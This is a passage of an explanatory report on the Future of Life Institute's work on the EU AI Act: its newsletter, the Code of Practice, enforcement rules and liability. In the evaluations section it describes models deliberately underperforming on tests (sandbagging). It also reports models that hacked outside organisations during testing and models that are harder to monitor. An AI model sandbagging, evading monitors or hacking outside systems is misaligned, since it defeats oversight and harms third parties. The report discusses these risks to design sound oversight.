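Both studies treat discrimination as a risk alongside loss of control and weapons. Critics of organisations like FLI doubt that it is so easy to give attention to both kinds of concern. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. They accept that long-term risks matter but criticise longtermism, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. They name FLI among the influential organisations in AI policy.

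Loi and colleagues object partly to the arithmetic. Suppose the future could hold a trillion people. A one per cent chance of extinction then counts as an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than everyone alive today, which outweighs any present injustice. But the one per cent comes from expert opinion about something that has never happened, so the calculation is much less exact than it looks. It is also unclear how the calculation would include a right not to suffer discrimination. They argue that choosing to calculate in this way favours one moral theory over others, even though preventing extinction seems a neutral aim because nobody opposes it.

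Loi and colleagues also object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because the public then debates how to control such systems rather than whether to build them. Companies can accept that debate because safety research makes them look responsible and costs them little, while rules on energy use or biased products would affect their business now. As evidence that the argument attracts funding, they cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research.

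Uuk had helped answer an earlier form of this criticism that January. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct what they call the Distraction Argument from newspaper articles, blogs and a *Nature* editorial. The argument, as they reconstruct it, is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

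Swoboda and colleagues find the evidence weak. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Public interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, held steady or grew while existential risk was in the news. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, which might do nothing about a system that escapes human control.

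On legislation they have the stronger argument, and the AI Act is evidence for it. Lawmakers added duties on systemic risk to a law that already covered recruitment software and credit scoring, and they kept both. MEPs later voted to delay the high-risk duties until December 2027, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, they did so to allow time for standards and guidance. The charge of inevitability also fits FLI badly, since it called for a pause in training and so evidently thinks people can choose not to build something.

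AlgorithmWatch's argument is stronger on funding and on the ethics of expected-value reasoning. Steady search traffic does not show how much funding or official time work on discrimination would otherwise have received, and Swoboda and colleagues offer little on either. They also don't discuss whether expected-value reasoning is a fair way to set priorities. But Loi and colleagues give no figure for spending on present harms to compare with the $336 million. Their argument also applies to FLI only to the extent that FLI relies on expected-value calculations, and its legislative papers relied mainly on present harms. Present and speculative risks have also become harder to separate since Loi and colleagues wrote, because by autumn 2026 the Commission was questioning AI companies about real incidents in which the companies lost control of their systems.

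Uuk is doing his doctorate at KU Leuven and writing a book with Lode Lauwaert, a philosopher there who co-wrote both the taxonomy and the paper on existential risk. The book was once titled *The AI Safety Endgame* and is now called *The AI Endgame*. It does not seem to have been published, since the Future of Life Institute still listed it as forthcoming from Wiley in September 2026.

### The newsletter

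Far more people probably know Uuk for his newsletter than for his research. He founded *The EU AI Act Newsletter* and still writes it. He published number 92 on 15 December 2025 and number 115 on 24 November 2026, an average of one every fifteen days. At that pace, the first edition would date from about spring 2022, when the Council was still arguing over whether to cover general-purpose AI at all.

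FLI has at various times reported that *The EU AI Act Newsletter* has over 40,000, nearly 50,000 and, by September 2026, over 50,000 subscribers. FLI's general newsletter, which covers all its work, has a little over 70,000. A narration service also reads each edition of the EU newsletter aloud for a podcast, in eight or nine minutes. The podcast feed had 64 episodes by the end of November 2026.

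*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) has its usual two sections, "Developments" and "Analyses", with a paragraph and a link for each item. The first covers official business: the second meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum, the tenth meeting of the AI Board (where member states coordinate), and a consultation on a form for assessing a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights. Uuk includes practical details, such as the deadline for comments and how companies can volunteer to test the form. In the second section, he summarises a *Financial Times* report on global AI rules, a Rapporteur article about the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and an open letter in which three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, call for full enforcement of the rules for the most capable models.

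The opening line of *The EU AI Act Newsletter* lists FLI as publisher, and the newsletter sometimes includes arguments by FLI staff. Edition 78, in May 2025, led with a piece by Uuk and the Estonian investor Sten Tamkivi. Uuk put both names in the summary at the top so readers could see whose view it was.

It is harder to tell whether the newsletter's selection of stories is slanted. The headline summaries of all five editions from 23 September to 24 November 2026 featured the risks or supervision of advanced models. That partly reflects the news, since the Commission's president had just made the subject central to her annual address. Uuk led with other subjects when they were in the news, such as regulatory sandboxes in December 2025 and watermarking in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

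The tilt is easier to see in which criticisms Uuk includes. In edition 115 he sets out the open letter's requests one by one, including independent checks on what companies declare, which FLI has wanted since 2022. He attributes the requests properly but includes no reply from a company. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) also highlights complaints about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. However, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* he recommends newsletters by Brakel and another FLI colleague, but also one by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who considers the extinction scenario very unlikely. These editions suggest a mild lean towards strict enforcement and frontier safety, more in what Uuk chooses than in how he words it. Measuring that lean would require a comparison with everything else published in the same fortnights.

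### The website and its tools

The newsletter has a companion website, artificialintelligenceact.eu, which Uuk created. His page *The AI Act* (Uuk, 2021) dates from 27 August 2021, the same month as FLI's first position paper on the draft. The most useful part for lawyers is the AI Act Explorer, which presents the law article by article, with its recitals and annexes, so that readers can search it and link to a single provision. Companies can use the Compliance Checker to answer questions about their role and system and see which duties are likely to apply, so a company reselling a chatbot would get different results from one building a recruitment tool.

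The site also has guides for small businesses and recruitment firms, summaries of the Code of Practice, and versions in French, German and Spanish. It ranks among the top search results for the AI Act worldwide, according to *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, the announcement of a talk by Uuk.

The newsletter plausibly benefits FLI in several ways and takes only a small team's time. FLI can reach officials and company lawyers every fortnight without asking for a meeting, and they have a reason to open the email even if they disagree with FLI. By choosing what to summarise, Uuk can bring an argument to people who would never read a position paper. Years of accurate summaries also make FLI look like a source of expertise, which helps when it submits comments on a technical measure. These benefits would help to explain how an organisation with a tenth of Google's lobbying budget gets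 a hearing. But FLI bases its description of the newsletter as "the go-to resource for EU policymakers" on the total number of subscribers, with no breakdown of who they are.

The audience also limits how far FLI can push its own views. A compliance officer who caught the site misstating a duty would go elsewhere, and the Commission now runs its own information platform and help desk for the Act. Even so, the site is not fully up to date. In 2026 its sign-up text still referred to the "proposed" AI Act, two years after its adoption.

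FLI is open about its role. It is named in the newsletter's first sentence and in the website's footer, and on the "About us" page it gives its EU Transparency Register number and invites questions about its recommendations on the Act. The disclosure is weakest for readers who reach a single article of the law through a search engine. The site's name and address sound official, FLI says in the footer only that it "maintains" the site, and readers have to click further to learn that FLI also campaigned over the provisions on the page.

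## The Code of Practice and the enforcement of the rules

### Drafting the Code

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice. The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they published successive drafts for comment. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the work on safety and security with six vice-chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Bengio, a computer scientist, had signed FLI's 2023 call for a pause in AI training. The concern about advanced AI that he shares with FLI is not evidence that FLI shaped the text.

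The first two drafts of the Code came out in November and December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final version followed on 10 July, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

The companies that would have to follow the Code lobbied together. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, marked confidential but now in the German Lobbyregister, model providers credited the chairs with some clarifications but still had many objections. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in 2025 that these companies had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had less direct access. Such meetings have a practical purpose, since only the developers know how they test their models, but the workshops also gave the companies more chances to argue for lighter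 duties.

The third draft caused the sharpest dispute. It required providers to assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It listed other risks in an appendix as optional. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), lawmakers who had negotiated the Act told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary". They wrote that Parliament and Council had never intended this during the trilogue. Civil society participants made a similar complaint in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), adding that the draft had downgraded child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

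FLI had reasons to sympathise with both sides. The four compulsory risks are close to the extreme dangers it exists to reduce. But Uuk's own studies had listed discrimination and damage to democracy as systemic risks, which supports the lawmakers' reading.

The final Code is a compromise. Every signatory must assess the four named risks and follow a set process to identify any others its model poses, including risks to fundamental rights. A provider can no longer ignore those other risks, but it has more freedom to conclude that its model does not pose them.

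### What the Code requires

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. These providers write a framework that sets out in advance how they will judge risk and what level they will accept. For each model, they then identify the risks, test for them, and compare the results with that level. If the risk is too high, they have to add safeguards or hold the model back. They must also protect the model against theft and send the AI Office a report on all this by the time of release.

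After release, the provider must report serious incidents. The deadline for a first report is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights.

FLI recovered some of the outside checking that negotiators had left out of the Act. The Code requires providers to have a model tested by independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the provider looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. This is weaker than the conformity assessment FLI wanted, because the provider picks the evaluators and no public authority has to approve the model. "Know your customer" checks remain only as an example, with the Code listing access limited to vetted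 users as one safeguard a provider might choose.

It is hard to tell how much FLI influenced these clauses, because outside testing had wide support among specialists and the chairs could have got the idea from many of the participants. FLI's public role was mostly to explain the result. Three weeks after the Code came out, it published *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain summary of every commitment. A Berlin event also listed Brakel as a speaker on the Code and systemic risk.

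By 30 July 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same legal duties under the Act as Google, but it must show in some other way that it meets them.

### Calls for delay and the Digital Omnibus

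A week before the Code appeared, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Laura Caroli, who had advised the rapporteur Benifei during the negotiations, argued against delay in a joint article with Uuk, saying the rules were ready. This was only just true for general-purpose models, since the Code and the Commission's guidelines both came out in July 2025 and the duties began on 2 August. The Commission could not enforce those duties for another year, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

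The argument was weaker for high-risk systems, which still lacked technical standards. The Commission proposed delaying those rules in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that also added the ninth ban. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that negotiations broke down in spring 2026 over machinery and medical devices. The centre-right in Parliament, with German support, wanted sector-specific laws to cover these products instead of the AI Act. The centre-left and several governments objected, and the German chancellor's coalition partner urged its MEPs to oppose him.

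Negotiators agreed in May to delay the high-risk rules. These now start in December 2027, and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned, so the delay largely did not affect the part of the Act FLI had worked on most.

### FLI's comments on model evaluations

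The Commission could not use those powers until it had an implementing regulation on how to inspect a model and conduct a case that might end in a fine. It published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments for four weeks. Uuk (2026) responded for FLI in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*.

Uuk supported much of the draft, especially the list of what the Commission may ask to see. The Act mentions access through an API (the interface through which customers' software uses a model) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The draft added the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers it runs on and any access that the provider's own employees have. Uuk's reason was that a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. An inspector who can only send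 questions and read answers may not notice this. Uuk cited METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which had warned that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging".

Uuk also welcomed the power to make a provider switch off logging, so that the provider cannot watch the inspectors and adapt the model to their tests. He supported interim measures, which let the Commission act against a dangerous model before it finishes a case, and a five-year time limit on imposing fines, which restarts when the Commission takes an investigative step.

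His seven recommendations can be compared with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July:

| FLI's recommendation | Final regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter independence rules for outside evaluators | Requires a declaration of interests and lets the Commission end an appointment, but has no fixed exclusion periods | Partly adopted |
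| Allow interim measures at any stage and confirm that they cover models already on the market | Allows them only before proceedings open and does not mention models already on the market | Not adopted |
| Keep a complainant's identity confidential by default | Protects confidential information in general, with no rule on identity | Not adopted |
| Set grounds and maximum amounts for periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies | Mentions the payments but sets neither | Not adopted |
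| Publish summaries of findings and let outside groups submit evidence | No provision | Not adopted |
| Match the length of an evaluation to the model's complexity and risk | No rule on length | Not adopted |
| Give access to the model both with and without its safeguards | Gives access to all elements needed for the evaluation, without mentioning such versions | Left open |

The last item may matter little in practice, because the general wording seems broad enough for the Commission to demand a version without safeguards. The Commission may have had no choice on penalty payments, since an implementing regulation cannot create new penalties.

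The refusal on complainants is more serious. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on a large company's model might find that the company has withheld safety information. The start-up may complain to the AI Office, but the company could then raise its prices or cut off the start-up's access. Under the final text, anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the accused company's side may see them. The full file goes only to named outside lawyers and experts, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. These limits protect business secrets, but a small firm might still fear that the company could work out who complained.

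Some of the changes benefited companies more than FLI. The draft gave a provider at least 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the final regulation gives it at least 21. The final regulation also requires that access be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, which is close to what AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had requested. The association had also wanted to remove employee-level access, but the Commission kept the wording FLI supported.

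### Who may inspect a model

Uuk's longest recommendation concerned the outside experts whom the Commission can appoint to evaluate models. The draft told the Commission to consider whether an expert shared owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, or had held a contract with one in the previous 12 months. Uuk thought this too narrow, because an academic with no contract might still depend on a company for research money or computing time, or sit on its advisory board. The Commission only had to take the listed ties into account, and experts did not have to declare their interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, restricts experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years.

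Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models, because they work for the companies that make them. Uuk therefore proposed different rules before and after 2 August 2028. Until then, experts could come straight from a provider, as long as they cut all current ties. Afterwards, a conflict of interest involving any provider in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. Ties from 12 to 36 months earlier would count only if they were to the company under evaluation, and they would not necessarily disqualify the expert.

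Take an engineer who leaves OpenAI on 1 January 2028. Under Uuk's proposal:

| Date of appointment | Time since leaving | May the engineer evaluate models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2028 | 6 months | Yes, even OpenAI's |
| 1 October 2028 | 9 months | No, not any provider's |
| 1 July 2029 | 18 months | Yes, but for OpenAI's the Commission must weigh the old job |
| 1 February 2031 | 37 months | Yes, the old job no longer counts |

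The engineer would have to publicly declare interests from the past three years and could not work for a provider for 12 months after the appointment. The work restriction is meant to stop evaluators from writing favourable reports in the hope of a job.

For the first two years, Uuk's plan was in one respect looser than the Commission's draft, which already counted contracts from the previous year. Although the Future of Life Institute distrusts companies' checks on themselves, it was willing to let former staff of those companies carry out the first official evaluations. The compromise is reasonable if there would otherwise be hardly any evaluators, but those first cases are likely to set the pattern for later ones.

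The final regulation has no changeover date, no automatic exclusion and no ban on taking a job afterwards. The Commission must look at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It may end an appointment if an expert's independence comes into serious doubt, whereas Uuk wanted to require it to do so. The declaration of interest matches his comments most closely. Uuk had pointed out that the Commission already required one from members of its scientific panel, under Article 10 of another regulation, and the final text applies that article to evaluators. This suggests that his comments had some influence but does not prove it, since other respondents could have noticed the same inconsistency.

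FLI returned to the protection of informants in November. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), by Uuk and Eliška Andrš, covers a parallel draft on AI systems instead of models. They supported its rules on limitation periods and access to the file, but asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information and for equal treatment over time limits. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes what appears to be the same draft, under which six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year limitation period, up to a limit of ten years.

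### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance and use its formal powers if those fail, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026).

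The AI Office has few people to enforce the rules. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in the evaluation unit. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people, and in October Uuk shared a *New York Times* figure of about 40 in the AI safety unit. These counts may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. By any of them, a few dozen specialists have to keep up with companies that release new models every few months.

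Within about three weeks of gaining its powers, the Commission sent companies formal requests for information on their safety practices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly received them, even though Meta had not signed the Code. Uuk reported that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many safety incidents had occurred, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

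The questions followed disclosures in July that OpenAI and Anthropic models had hacked outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers such cases. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Jimmy Farrell of the non-profit Pour Demain had argued that spring, about a different model, that the Act addresses systemic risks throughout a model's life, including pre-training, the first and largest phase of training. On that reading, the AI Office would have a basis for some oversight before release if the developer plans to release the model in the EU. But the argument would give the Office little basis for overseeing a model that a company keeps for internal use.

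The Commission insists that the law is sufficient. According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), it cites the duty to assess and reduce risks and the threat of large fines or bans. Virkkunen repeated this view at a summit in Dublin in October. Axel Voss, from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

In an interview that month with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Uuk called 2 August a key milestone and stressed how many tools the AI Office now has, from information requests to fines. He also described several MEPs' concern that the public and European businesses are not fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that can cause harm, though he presented this mostly as the MEPs' argument. His emphasis on existing powers fits FLI's formal comments, in which it tried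 to strengthen enforcement of the Act without reopening its main duties.

### The renewed case for liability rules

Fines under the Act do not compensate the people a company has harmed. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In 2023 FLI wanted the directive to go further and make developers of general-purpose AI liable without proof of fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

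The choice between fault-based liability and liability without fault matters greatly to someone harmed by an advanced model. To prove fault, a victim has to show what the developer should have done differently, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Liability without fault removes the need for that proof and gives developers a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has foreseen. However, it makes careful developers pay as well as careless ones, and a small company may be unable to insure itself against a rare but enormous claim.

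After the summer's incidents, MEPs including Benifei, Voss and Kim van Sparrentak pointed out gaps in the law, and some MEPs proposed adding liability provisions. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It covers software and does not require proof of fault, but only individuals can claim under it, and only for products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. If an AI agent broke into a business's servers during a laboratory test, the business's claim would probably fail both conditions.
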